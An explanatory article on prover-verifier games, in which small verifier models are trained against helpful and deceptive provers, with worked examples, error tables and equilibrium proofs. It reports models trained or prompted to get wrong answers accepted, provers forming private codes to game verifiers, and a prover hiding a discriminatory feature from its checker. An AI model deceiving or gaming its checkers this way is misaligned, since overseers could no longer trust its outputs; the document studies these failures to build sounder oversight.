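# Training verifiers against helpful and deceptive provers together

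## What does it mean to train a verifier on honest and deceptive arguments together?

In machine learning, a verifier is a model that reads an argument for an answer and judges whether the answer is right. The prover, usually a larger and more capable model, writes the argument. Researchers train such pairs because language models increasingly produce work that people struggle to check, and a small model that people have reason to trust might do part of the checking for them. However, a stronger model may find wrong answers that the small model accepts. One response is to include such attacks in training, so that the verifier learns from two provers at once. A helpful prover earns reward when the verifier accepts its arguments for correct answers, and a deceptive prover earns reward when the verifier accepts a wrong answer.

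### A school arithmetic problem

In one problem from OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. The paper describes an experiment with two models from the GPT-4 family. The larger model wrote solutions, and the smaller one, which had roughly a thousandth of the pretraining compute, scored them. This difference in size or training compute is called the capability gap.

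In the first round of training, the deceptive prover correctly worked out that Shawna is 9, then multiplied 5 by 9 and wrote 36. By the third round, its multiplication was correct and the error was in how it interpreted the problem. It gave Shawna's age as 3 times 5, which makes her 15 and her father 75. A hurried reader could miss either error, but catching the later one requires rereading the question.

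In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, the full paper on the experiment, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used one large model for both provers and assigned the role in the prompt. A program compared each final answer with the recorded one, the ground-truth label. In outline, the helpful role received more reward the higher the verifier scored a correct solution, and the deceptive role ("sneaky" in the paper) received more reward the higher the verifier scored an incorrect one. The verifier learned from the labels to predict which solutions were correct, but when it scored a solution it had only the problem and the solution's text.

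Training alternated between the provers and the verifier. After each round of prover training, the new solutions, including wrong ones that had scored well, went into the next verifier's training data. OpenAI reports that an exploit that worked in one round no longer convinced the verifier in the next, so the deceptive prover had to find another.

### The origin in interactive proofs

The idea of a weak but trusted checker questioning a strong but untrusted prover is about four decades old. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989; first version 1985) describes a prover with unlimited computing power and a verifier that has only a modest amount of time but can flip coins. László Babai independently proposed a similar system in 1985. Babai and Moran (1988) explain it through King Arthur, who recognises Merlin's supernatural intellect but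 does not trust him. Some machine-learning papers call the verifier Arthur, the helpful prover Merlin and the deceptive prover Morgana.

A weak verifier can check a more powerful prover's claim by questioning it. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard example about graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs count as the same if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose a prover claims that two large graphs are different, and the verifier has no efficient way to check this alone. The verifier secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles its labels, sends the result to the prover and asks which graph it came from. If the graphs differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled copy could have come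 from either, so any prover is right only half the time. After twenty repetitions, a false claim survives with a probability below one in a million.

Two properties make this a proof system:

- Completeness: some prover exists that, for every true claim, gets the verifier to accept with probability at least 1 − ε_c.
- Soundness: for every false claim, and whatever prover argues for it, the verifier accepts with probability at most ε_s.

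The two small numbers, ε_c and ε_s, are the error rates. In the graph example, ε_c is 0 and ε_s is (1/2)^k after k repetitions. By design, completeness needs only one good prover, while soundness must hold against every prover, including ones nobody has thought of. The verifier therefore needs to trust only its own coin flips. As Goldwasser and colleagues point out, it doesn't need to trust the prover or even know the prover's program.

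### What changes when the verifier has to learn

No theorem of this kind covers a neural network that judges school arithmetic. The graph verifier follows a procedure that someone designed and proved sound, but for most tasks no such procedure exists. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, give the example of a program that must meet a specification written partly in ordinary language, where the usual formal tools do not apply. Their verifier has to learn how to check from labelled examples. Researchers then have to measure completeness and soundness instead of proving them, and the results cover only the provers they tested.

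Kirchner and colleagues therefore relax both properties. Their version of completeness requires that the helpful prover is usually right and that the verifier accepts most of its correct solutions. Soundness requires that the verifier rarely accepts wrong solutions that an attacker found with limited optimisation. Even their strict definition of soundness considers only attackers from the same model family as the helpful prover. This is much weaker than soundness against every prover, but it suits a developer who knows which models the verifier will check.

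Their strict definition of completeness also requires the prover to solve every problem. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, require only that the verifier accept the prover's solution whenever it is correct, and treat how often the prover finds a correct solution as a separate matter. This narrower definition is more useful for studying verifiers, because a prover's failure to solve a problem and a verifier's rejection of a correct solution are different faults with different remedies.

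A learned checker can fall far short of a designed one. Shu and colleagues test current AI agents as provers against checking programs, under protocols whose soundness error (the chance of accepting a false claim) is at most 2⁻²³, about one in eight million. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), by contrast, the verifier was Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 with no special training. The larger Sonnet 4.6 argued for deliberately wrong answers to questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, and the verifier accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs (6.1%). The count rose to 18 of 198 (9.1%) when the prover's instructions also said that the verifier was a smaller model and told the prover to keep up a convincing defence. The provers had only these instructions and had not been trained against this verifier, so a prover with thousands of attempts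 to learn from could well do better.

According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a language-model verifier can both reject sound arguments and accept flawed ones when a question is near the limit of its competence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, its accuracy fell nearly to chance.

### Four ways to present the arguments

Experiments differ in how the helpful and deceptive arguments reach the verifier, and so in what it has to go on.

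The simplest design has a single prover. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) rewarded the prover for getting the verifier to answer "yes", whatever the truth. The same network therefore helps when "yes" is right and deceives when it is wrong. In one task, the verifier has to decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign, and the prover sends it a pair of coordinates. These point to the plus if there is one, and otherwise to the patch that looks most like one. The verifier sees both the image and the coordinates, but because the prover always argues for "yes", it has to check the patch to determine whether the argument is honest. The share of deceptive arguments in this design equals the share of questions whose true answer is "no".

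Adding a second prover can separate the helpful and deceptive roles. In the arithmetic experiment, the verifier sees a problem and one complete solution, without a label showing which role produced it. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, apply the same idea to images. Merlin and Morgana each select a small part of a picture, and Arthur sees one such part without knowing who sent it. He may name a class or answer "Don't know!". Giving that answer when Merlin sent the part lowers completeness, because Arthur has missed a correct classification. It doesn't reduce soundness when Morgana sent the part, since soundness only requires that she not get him to name the wrong class. Kirchner and colleagues liken hearing one unlabelled side at a time to consultancy, in which a judge listens to a single adviser who may be arguing for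 the right or the wrong answer.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) have two agents answer the same question and then take turns making short statements to a judge, who reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. In their example, one agent proposes Alaska for a holiday and the other proposes Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Either argument alone would have misled the judge about something. Neither agent is assigned the deceptive role in advance. The design depends on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

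The remaining design plants errors in correct work. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, train a "sneaky generator" that rewrites one correct step of a mathematical solution as a wrong one. The verifier, which they call a critic, is given the problem, the solution so far and the next step, which may be intact or corrupted. If the critic catches the error, it gets +1 and the generator gets −1; if it misses, the rewards are reversed. Individual steps have no answer key, so to check that a rewritten step is wrong, Chen and colleagues have another model finish the solution many times from each version. They keep the pair only if the original leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the corrupted version never does. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, use a similar game to train models that score reasoning step by step. Half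 of their verifier's training steps come from reference solutions, and the other half from current and earlier versions of the corruptor.

Training with a corruptor doesn't require a helpful prover, because the correct steps come from outside the game. This can improve the checker, but unlike the arithmetic experiment, it doesn't reward any model for making its solutions easier to check.

### Errors, confidence and the mix

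A verifier can accept wrong solutions, reject correct ones, and have too much or too little confidence in its judgments. Suppose a verifier judges 100 solutions, half of them correct. It gives every solution it accepts an 80% chance of being correct, and every solution it rejects a 5% chance.

| | Accepts (states 80%) | Rejects (states 5%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 48 | 2 | 50 |
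| Answer is wrong | 12 | 38 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The 12 wrong answers the verifier accepted are false acceptances, or failures of soundness, and make up 24% of all the wrong answers. The 2 right answers it rejected are false rejections, or failures of completeness, and make up 4% of the right ones. A verifier is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often the solutions are right. This one is perfectly calibrated, since 48 of the 60 solutions it rated at 80% are right, as are 2 of the 40 it rated at 5%. A verifier that stated 50% for all hundred solutions would be just as well calibrated, but it would be useless because it couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

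The 80% figure also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. If the same verifier, with the same two error rates, receives 20 right answers and 80 wrong ones, it accepts about 19 of each, so an accepted answer has only a 50% chance of being right.

This is why the proportions in training matter. The mixing ratio is the share of deceptive arguments in the verifier's training, or equivalently their weight α in the quantity that training minimises:

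loss = (1 − α) × loss on helpful arguments + α × loss on deceptive arguments

Kirchner and colleagues set α to one half in their formal game. The share of deceptive arguments can differ from the share of wrong answers, because a helpful prover also makes mistakes.

Prover strength, meaning how often a prover finds an argument that convinces the verifier when one exists, also affects how often accepted answers are right. If the split is even again but the deceptive prover succeeds twice as often as before, the verifier accepts 24 wrong answers alongside its 48 right ones. Answers it rates as 80% likely to be right are then right only 67% of the time. A weak deceptive prover can therefore make a poor verifier look good by failing to find the arguments that would fool it. A low rate of false acceptance reflects both the verifier's skill and the deceptive prover's weakness, and separating the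 two takes some work.

Anyone who relies on such a verifier needs to know whether training against a deceptive prover makes it hard to manipulate in general, or only teaches it to resist the tricks that one prover found. They also need to know how the ratio of honest to deceptive arguments in training and the strength of each prover affect the verifier's stated confidence, since the mix of arguments in use will seldom match the mix in training.

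## What goes wrong when the verifier meets only one kind of prover?

A verifier that trains only with a helpful prover never sees a convincing argument for a wrong answer, so training does little to reward checking. The verifier can learn to rely on a signal that accompanies right answers in training but that any deceptive prover could copy. If it trains only with a deceptive prover that always argues for wrong answers, it can get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

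### Private codes

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) described the problem with helpful provers in selective rationalisation, which tries to make text classifiers show their reasons. One network, the generator, selects a few words from a text, and another, the predictor, classifies the text from those words alone. Both networks succeed when the predictor is right, so the generator is in effect a helpful prover. Ideally it would select the words that justify the label.

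In a toy example from Yu and colleagues, the generator selects the first word of every text in one class and the last word of every text in the other. The predictor can then classify every text correctly from the word's position, whatever the word means. They call this degeneration.

They found signs of it in beer reviews, where the task was to tell whether the reviewer liked the beer's appearance. An earlier system by Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) tended to select colour words. From a review that praised a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", it selected "dark-brown/black color". Most of these reviews begin with the colour, so the generator could use some colours to signal a good rating and others to signal a bad one. This example is only suggestive, since drinkers may well care about colour.

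Yu and colleagues found stronger evidence in a further experiment. They gave the generator a prediction of the label, made from the full text, before it selected any words. The predictor then reached 87.0% accuracy from the selected words, almost the same as a classifier that read the full text (87.1%). But a separate predictor, trained only on the unselected words, reached 85.8%, compared with 83.1% when the selection was random, so the generator was leaving most of the evidence in the discarded text.

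On a related set of reviews, the same change raised accuracy from 82.1% to 87.1%, but the share of selected words that matched human annotations fell from 86% to 68%. Choosing by accuracy alone would have favoured the system with the worse explanations. Information about the answer made the generator better at signalling it, which is worrying if provers are supposed to be more capable than their verifiers.

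Wäldchen and colleagues explain the same failure with pictures of boats and islands. Sea and sky appear equally often in both classes, so a patch of either doesn't indicate a picture's class. But Merlin, the helpful prover, can send a patch of sea whenever the picture shows a boat and a patch of sky whenever it shows an island. Arthur, the verifier, sees only the patches Merlin sends. Every patch of sea he sees comes from a picture of a boat, and every patch of sky from a picture of an island, so he classifies every picture correctly without seeing a boat or an island.

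### How a deceptive prover breaks the code

Morgana, the deceptive prover, can exploit this immediately by sending a patch of sky from a picture of a boat, to which Arthur answers "island". After enough of these mistakes, Arthur learns to answer "Don't know!" to patches of sea or sky. He can't tell who sent a patch, so Merlin's sea and sky patches stop working too. Merlin now does better by sending part of the boat, which Morgana can't find in a picture of an island.

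The argument goes back to *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019). Their example of a private code is a generator that selects a comma for one class and a full stop for the other. They add a second generator, which selects words from texts of the wrong class and tries to pass them off as evidence for the right one. Texts of both classes contain commas and full stops, so the second generator can copy the code.

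They also work out how far such copying can go. Suppose the helpful generator selects a word in a fraction f of positive reviews, and the word occurs in a fraction g of negative reviews. The deceptive generator's best response is to select it in a fraction min(f, g) of negative reviews, because it does best by matching the helpful generator's frequency but can only select the word where it occurs.

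As an example with invented numbers, if the helpful generator selects a comma in 90% of positive reviews and 95% of negative reviews contain one, the deceptive generator can also select a comma in 90% of negative reviews, which makes it worthless as evidence. If the helpful generator instead selects "delicious" in 40% of positive reviews and only 5% of negative reviews contain the word, the deceptive generator can select it in at most 5% of negative reviews. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, a review in which "delicious" is selected is then still at least eight times as likely to be positive as negative. The helpful generator therefore does best by selecting words that are much more common in the class it is arguing for.

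This result assumes that words occur independently, which is not true of real text. Wäldchen and colleagues drop that assumption and prove a bound that also covers imperfect players.

Merlin and Arthur also developed a private code in an experiment with census records. Arthur had to tell men from women, a task meant to model an employer who hires only men and wants to hide it. Merlin could send one feature of each person's record, but was penalized for sending "sex" itself. When training gave no weight to Morgana's arguments, Merlin sent the education entry for men and the working-hours entry for women. Arthur could then tell men from women by which entry arrived, without using its contents.

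Wäldchen and colleagues then gave Morgana's arguments a weight of 0.67 in Arthur's loss. Under the same penalty, Merlin went back to sending "sex" openly. Under a penalty almost three times as large, Merlin hid it, but Arthur's accuracy fell to 45%, so the discrimination no longer worked.

The one exception came when the researchers restored marital status and relationship, two features that correlate strongly with sex and that they had removed for the main experiment. Merlin then mostly sent "relationship", and accuracy reached 71% despite the larger penalty. A deceptive prover can stop a verifier from relying on arbitrary signals, but not from relying on a real correlation that people would rather it ignored.

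### Two toy tasks from 2021

Anil and colleagues compared verifiers trained in a prover-verifier game with verifiers trained alongside a purely helpful prover. Both tasks were toy problems, one of which ran on a laptop. The tasks are now mainly of historical interest, but the test used on the trained verifiers is still good.

The simpler task is the binary erasure channel, named after a channel in communication theory that sometimes delivers a blank instead of a 0 or a 1. The prover sees a bit and sends one of 16 tokens. The verifier sees only the token and has to guess the bit. The prover can't send token 1 when the bit is 0, or token 0 when the bit is 1, but it can send any of the other 14 tokens in either case. The prover always tries to get the verifier to answer 1. Only token 1 proves that the bit is 1, so a sound verifier must answer 0 to every other token.

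The verifier received five updates for every prover update. Anil and colleagues found that the extra updates helped stop the verifier from ignoring the prover's messages early in training. The verifier first learned that token 0 means 0, and by about iteration 400 it was learning to accept only token 1.

The other task, FindThePlus, is to search for a blue plus sign. Each image is a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue pixels containing a single 3-by-3 plus. The prover's message is a list of 32 numbers, which the verifier converts into positions for four movable windows. The verifier sees only what the windows show, so it depends on the prover's advice about where to look, though it can ignore that advice. One verifier update per prover update was enough for this task. Training the prover on the classification task before the game began also helped, because its first messages then contained useful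 information.

For comparison, Anil and colleagues trained verifiers on the same tasks with a prover that always argued for the right answer.

### Attacking a frozen verifier

A verifier can end training with high accuracy without checking proofs. It may have found a "tell", a quirk in the messages this particular prover sends when the claim is false, which a different prover might not have. Anil and colleagues therefore froze each verifier, so that it could no longer adapt, and attacked it in two ways. They trained the prover against it for another 500 steps. They also used an optimisation algorithm, L-BFGS, to adjust the prover's messages directly and make the verifier as likely as possible to accept.

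All the verifiers still accepted every true claim. On false claims, the game-trained verifiers scored 1.0 against both attacks on the erasure channel. On FindThePlus, they scored 1.0 against the retrained prover and 0.99 against directly optimised messages. The verifiers trained with a helpful prover scored 0 in all four tests.

The paper is inconsistent about what these scores measure. The headings of its results tables call them precision, which is the share of accepted claims that are true. The captions call them specificity, which is the share of false claims that the verifier rejects. The difference is large for a bad verifier, as these figures for a test set with equal numbers of true and false claims show:

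| Verifier | True claims accepted (recall) | False claims rejected (specificity) | Accepted claims that are true (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game-trained, at its lowest score | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Accepts everything | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 1.0 | undefined |

A verifier that accepts every true claim can't have a precision of zero on a set where half the claims are true. The zeros make sense as specificity, and they mean that the attacks succeeded on every false claim. Specificity is more useful than precision here because it measures soundness directly and doesn't depend on the proportion of true claims.

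On the erasure channel, a helpful prover and its verifier can settle on any of the 14 neutral tokens as a sign for 1, and nothing in their training discourages it. The only kind of false claim in this task is a bit of 0 presented as a 1, so a single neutral token that the verifier accepts is enough to make every false claim succeed and bring the score to exactly zero.

The near-perfect scores for game training are best cases. On the erasure channel, Anil and colleagues kept training until the frozen verifier reached a perfect score. On FindThePlus, where performance fluctuated throughout training, they reported the best of four runs, at the checkpoint where the verifier did best against optimised messages, so they selected the verifier using one of the attacks they then reported. The results show that the game can produce a robust verifier on these tasks, but not how often it will. Anil and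 colleagues also acknowledge that their search may have missed false proofs the verifier would accept.

Selection alone is still unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between 0.99 and 0. Anil and colleagues also prove theorems about which versions of the game have a reliable verifier as their stable outcome.

### Rejecting everything

Now suppose the verifier trains only with a deceptive prover, and the prover's answers are always wrong. This is realistic for a deceptive prover. Kim and Lee, for example, tell theirs the right answer so that it can avoid giving it.

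Let v be the probability that the verifier assigns to an answer being right. Under the usual log loss, the loss on a wrong answer is −ln(1 − v), which is zero when v is zero. A verifier trained only against deceptive provers sees only wrong answers, so every example pushes v down, whatever the argument contains. Once the verifier always outputs zero, its loss is zero and training no longer changes it. Its soundness is perfect because no deceiver can convince it, but its completeness is zero because it also rejects every right answer. Given 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, it rejects all 100, so its judgements are useless.

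A few honest arguments remove the perfect score, but they don't immediately give the verifier much reason to read. Suppose the mixing ratio is α, the deceptive prover is always wrong and the helpful prover is always right. A verifier that ignores the arguments and gives every answer the same probability does best with v = 1 − α. Its average loss is then:

−α ln α − (1 − α) ln(1 − α)

A verifier that ignores the arguments and always predicts the share that are deceptive, α, has a loss of 0.69 when that share is half. A perfect verifier would have a loss of zero, so reading the arguments can lower the loss by at most 0.69. This maximum falls to 0.33 when 90% of the arguments are deceptive, to 0.06 at 99%, and to zero when all of them are. It is symmetric around an even split, so it also falls to zero as α approaches zero, where the verifier can do well by accepting everything.

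The "Don't know!" option gives Arthur the same incentive in the Merlin-Arthur game, since only his loss on Merlin's arguments gives him a reason to commit to a class. That reason can be too weak even with both provers. Wäldchen and colleagues found that when Merlin could send only a very small part of an image, Arthur tended to give up on one of the two classes and do well on the other.

A more severe case appears in *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025), which scaled the Merlin-Arthur game to much harder image collections. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, a version that exchanged pixels reached 96% soundness but only 15% completeness. Arthur was hard to fool mainly because he seldom committed to any class, right or wrong. An ordinary image classifier got 81% of the same pictures right.

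Arthur had trained with both provers, so a missing helpful prover can't explain the result. Turan and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of optimising a selection of raw pixels. They had a pretrained model score each image against a fixed vocabulary of concepts, then let the provers choose 32 of those concepts to send. Completeness rose to 83% and soundness to 99.99%.

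## Under which rules of play does a reliable verifier emerge in theory?

A verifier and a prover that learn from each other can settle into a stable pattern in which the verifier checks arguments properly, or one in which it doesn't. Game theory can identify these patterns from each player's objective and who must commit first. One order of commitment rewards the prover for proving true claims, while another rewards it for revealing nothing.

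### Two kinds of equilibrium

Let v be the verifier's strategy and p the prover's, and let L_v(v, p) and L_p(v, p) be the losses that the verifier and prover, respectively, try to minimise. A strategy is a complete rule of behaviour, such as a network's trained weights, rather than a single move.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair (v*, p*) in which neither player can do better by changing alone:

L_v(v*, p*) ≤ L_v(v, p*) for every v

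L_p(v*, p*) ≤ L_p(v*, p) for every p

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player leads by committing to a strategy, and the other follows with its best response. If the verifier leads and p*(v) is the prover's best response to v, then the verifier chooses

v* = the v that minimises L_v(v, p*(v))

In a verifier-first equilibrium, the verifier compares its options after the prover has adapted to each one, whereas in a Nash equilibrium it assumes the prover's strategy stays the same.

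### Eight orders of play

Anil and colleagues study yes/no questions with a single prover that always argues for "yes". The verifier's loss is −ln of the probability it gives to the true answer, and the prover's is −ln of the probability the verifier gives to "yes". They assume that the verifier has a perfectly complete and sound rule available, and their theorems are about whether the players will end up using such a rule.

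The order of play depends on when the question appears as well as when each of the two players chooses. There are eight possible orders, including those in which the players choose at the same time. In the table, equilibrium is "necessary" if every sound and complete protocol is an equilibrium, and "sufficient" if every equilibrium is a sound and complete protocol.

| Order of events | Necessary? | Sufficient? | What goes wrong |
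|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, question | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, question, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Both players together, question | Yes | No | Failure to coordinate |
| Prover, verifier, question | No | No | Prover sends no information |
| Question, both players together | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Question, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Question, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
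| Prover, question, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |

The trivial verifier appears whenever the verifier chooses its strategy after the question is set. It can then choose "always yes" or "always no", whichever is correct for that question, and get a loss of zero without reading any argument. In machine learning, this would amount to using the correct answer to fit new weights for each question, and those weights would be useless for the next one.

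When the prover commits first and the verifier second, the prover does best by sending the same uninformative message every time. Anil and colleagues call this "flood-the-zone", after the political tactic of swamping the media until people can't tell what is true.

If the players choose their strategies at the same time, before the question appears, a good protocol is a Nash equilibrium, but so is a bad one in which the verifier ignores the prover and the prover sends noise. Both players would have to change at once to leave the bad equilibrium, because a prover gains nothing by sending proofs to a verifier that ignores them, and a verifier gains nothing by reading noise.

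A verifier that leads can escape from this position on its own. If it commits to the perfect rule, the prover's best response is to prove every true claim, because that is the only way to get a "yes", and the verifier's loss is then zero. Any rule that sometimes accepts a false claim, or that no prover can satisfy on some true one, has a loss above zero, so a leading verifier would abandon it. This argument is the core of the proof that verifier-first equilibrium is necessary and sufficient.

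The result is the same whether the prover chooses its strategy before or after the question appears. The previous section described an attack on frozen verifiers for each case. Retraining the prover produces one policy for all questions before any appear, while directly optimising the messages tailors an attack to each question after it appears.

### The erasure channel by hand

The binary erasure channel from the previous section is small enough to solve by hand. The bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The 14 neutral tokens all work alike, so we can treat them as one blank. Let a be the probability that the prover sends token 1 when the bit is 1, and b the probability that it sends token 0 when the bit is 0. Otherwise it sends a blank. The verifier answers 1 with probability q₁ after token 1, q₀ after token 0, and q_blank after a blank.

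Suppose the prover commits first. The verifier's best response is to answer with the true odds:

q₁ = 1, q₀ = 0, q_blank = (1 − a) / (2 − a − b)

If the prover ever sends token 0, its loss is infinite, because the verifier then has no doubt that the bit is 0. So b = 0, and the prover's loss becomes

L_p = ½ (2 − a) ln[(2 − a) / (1 − a)]

This is 0.69 at a = 0, 0.82 at a = 0.5 and 1.32 at a = 0.9, and it grows without limit as a approaches 1. The prover therefore does best with a = 0, which means sending a blank every time, so the verifier learns nothing and has to guess. Proving more often that a bit is 1 makes a blank stronger evidence that the bit is 0, and the prover loses more from this than it gains from the proofs.

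Now let the verifier commit first. The prover will respond with whichever permitted token has the best chance of acceptance, so the verifier's loss is

L_v = −½ ln max(q₁, q_blank) − ½ ln[1 − max(q₀, q_blank)]

A lenient verifier with q₁ = 1, q₀ = 0 and q_blank = 0.5 has a loss of 0.35, all of it from zeros for which the prover sends a blank to win acceptance. Lowering q_blank doesn't increase the loss on the ones, since the prover can send token 1 for those. The loss reaches zero only at q₁ = 1 and q₀ = q_blank = 0, which is the sound and complete rule.

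If the prover has to choose one policy for both bits, its average loss against this strict verifier is always infinite, because the verifier rejects every 0 with certainty. Sending token 1 rather than a blank when the bit is 1 therefore does not lower its average loss. A little smoothing, which Anil and colleagues add in training anyway, fixes this. If the verifier's output stays between 0.01 and 0.99, sending token 1 instead of a blank cuts the prover's loss on a bit of 1 from 4.6 to 0.01.

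With simultaneous play, both outcomes are Nash equilibria, but Anil and colleagues prove that simultaneous gradient descent finds the good one on this task, provided the prover starts by using every token sometimes and the verifier learns much faster than the prover. At each step the prover treats the verifier's current responses as fixed. Token 1 has a better chance of acceptance than a blank, so the prover sends it more often, ignoring that this will make the verifier less likely to accept blanks. The good result depends on the prover ignoring this effect, because a prover that accounted for it would move a in the opposite direction.

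The advantage of letting the checking side lead is specific to this game and its rewards. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses a different game, in which a prover called Alice leads and an estimator called Bob follows. An Alice who always gives correct answers wins against any Bob, so she can safely commit first. To catch a dishonest Alice, the proof constructs a Bob by playing her repeatedly against herself, which is possible only once her strategy is fixed.

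### The version with two roles

A prover that writes solutions to open-ended problems also chooses the answer, so the yes/no game no longer fits. Kirchner and colleagues therefore analyse their game with a helpful and a deceptive role, which write the solutions h(x) and s(x) to a problem x. Let c(x, z) be 1 if the solution z has the right final answer and 0 otherwise, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, between 0 and 1. The verifier minimises its average loss over an equal mixture:

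L_v = ½ E[ l(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x))) ] + ½ E[ l(v(x, s(x)), c(x, s(x))) ]

Here E is the average over problems, and l is any loss that is zero when the score equals c and positive otherwise. (Unequal weights change what an uncertain verifier should report, which a later section takes up.)

The prover's reward r(v, q) depends on the verifier's score and on whether the solution fits the assigned role. A fit, q = 1, means a right answer in the helpful role or a wrong one in the deceptive role. The reward must meet two conditions:

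- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all scores v₁ and v₂. A solution that fits the role always earns more than one that doesn't, however convincing the misfit is.
- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂. Among solutions that fit the role, a more convincing one earns more.

For example, a reward equal to the score for a fitting solution and −2 for any other would satisfy both.

In Kirchner and colleagues' Theorem 1, provers can map each problem to any solution. A verifier v* and a helpful prover h* then belong to a verifier-first equilibrium exactly when they are strictly complete and sound, meaning that h* solves every problem and v* gives h*'s solutions a score of 1 and every wrong solution a score of 0.

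A complete and sound pair is an equilibrium, whichever wrong solution the deceptive role writes. The helpful role already earns r(1, 1), the highest possible reward. The deceptive role earns r(0, 1) and can't improve on that, since every other wrong solution also scores 0 and a right one would not fit the role. The verifier's loss is zero, so it can't improve either.

The other direction starts from an equilibrium and rules out each way it could fail:

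1. The verifier's loss is zero. Kirchner and colleagues take this as given.
2. The helpful role solves every problem. If it got one wrong, swapping in a right solution would raise its reward by the first condition, whatever the verifier's score.
3. The verifier gives those solutions a score of 1. Any lower score on a right solution would make its loss positive.
4. The verifier gives every wrong solution a score of 0. Suppose instead that some wrong solution z to a problem x scores above 0. Because the verifier's loss is zero, whatever the deceptive role now writes for x is either a wrong solution with a score of 0 or a right one with a score of 1. Switching to z would earn more than a wrong solution that scores 0, by the second condition, and more than any right solution, by the first. So the deceptive role was not at its best response, which contradicts the equilibrium.

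Step 4 depends on the deceptive role. Without it, the verifier could have zero loss even if it would accept wrong solutions that no prover had sent.

Kim and Lee prove a similar theorem for a helpful prover that has to defend a fixed answer supplied by another model. When that answer is wrong, the helpful and deceptive provers are both trying to get the verifier to accept a wrong answer. At equilibrium, the verifier is still sound, and it accepts the helpful prover's solutions whenever the given answer is right.

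### What the proof needs from the players

Steps 2 and 4 change the prover's solution to a single problem and leave the others unchanged. A neural network can't do that in general, because its solutions all come from the same weights. It also may not be able to produce every wrong solution that would succeed. If the deceptive prover can't produce z, the verifier can accept z without penalty, and step 4 fails. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that language models cover only a subset of the mappings in the theorem, and that these models sample their outputs at random instead of following a fixed mapping. For a real prover class, the argument supports soundness only against the solutions those provers can produce.

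Step 1 has a hidden assumption that the verifier can be a perfect classifier. Kim and Lee justify the step by pointing out that a perfect classifier would have zero loss, so a leading verifier can always secure zero. But a perfect classifier recognises the right answer even when the reasoning is missing or nonsensical. If a problem has only a few possible answers, such a classifier could try each one and would hardly need a prover.

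Step 1 can rest on a weaker assumption, close to the one Anil and colleagues make. The verifier needs only a rule that accepts at least one correct solution to every problem and no wrong ones. The rule may reject many correct solutions that the verifier can't follow, because the helpful prover's best response is to write one that passes. This incentive is the theoretical reason to expect the game to improve legibility.

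A weak verifier may lack even such a rule. Suppose that on a tenth of the problems, every correct solution has a wrong counterpart that looks identical to the verifier. The deceptive prover can then match whatever the helpful prover sends. Under log loss with equal weights, the verifier can do no better on these problems than to give a score of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 on them and about 0.07 overall. Because the loss can't reach zero, step 1 fails, and so does the rest of the proof. The game can still have an equilibrium, but on those problems the verifier neither accepts the right solutions nor rejects the wrong ones.

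Something like this may have happened when Kirchner and colleagues tried a verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute and training became unstable. They suspect that checking was fundamentally impossible for such a small model, although they couldn't rule out badly chosen training settings.

A score of 0.5 at least shows correctly that the verifier doesn't know whether a claim is true. A verifier of limited capacity can also judge common claims better, in some cases, by accepting a rare kind of false claim. An average loss may then favour this verifier, even though someone can reliably fool it with claims of the rare kind.

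### Average loss and worst-case loss

Hammond and Adam-Day base their objection to the equilibrium theorem of Anil and colleagues on a looser standard from interactive proofs, under which a protocol is valid if its completeness error and soundness error add up to less than 1. According to their Proposition 7, being a verifier-first equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for validity, even when a valid protocol with no completeness error exists. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Anil and colleagues, which assumed a rule with no errors of either kind.

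The erasure channel shows that a verifier can be valid without being in equilibrium. A verifier that accepts token 1 with probability 0.9 and anything else with probability 0.2 is valid, since its errors add up to 0.3. But it isn't in equilibrium, because the strict rule has a lower loss.

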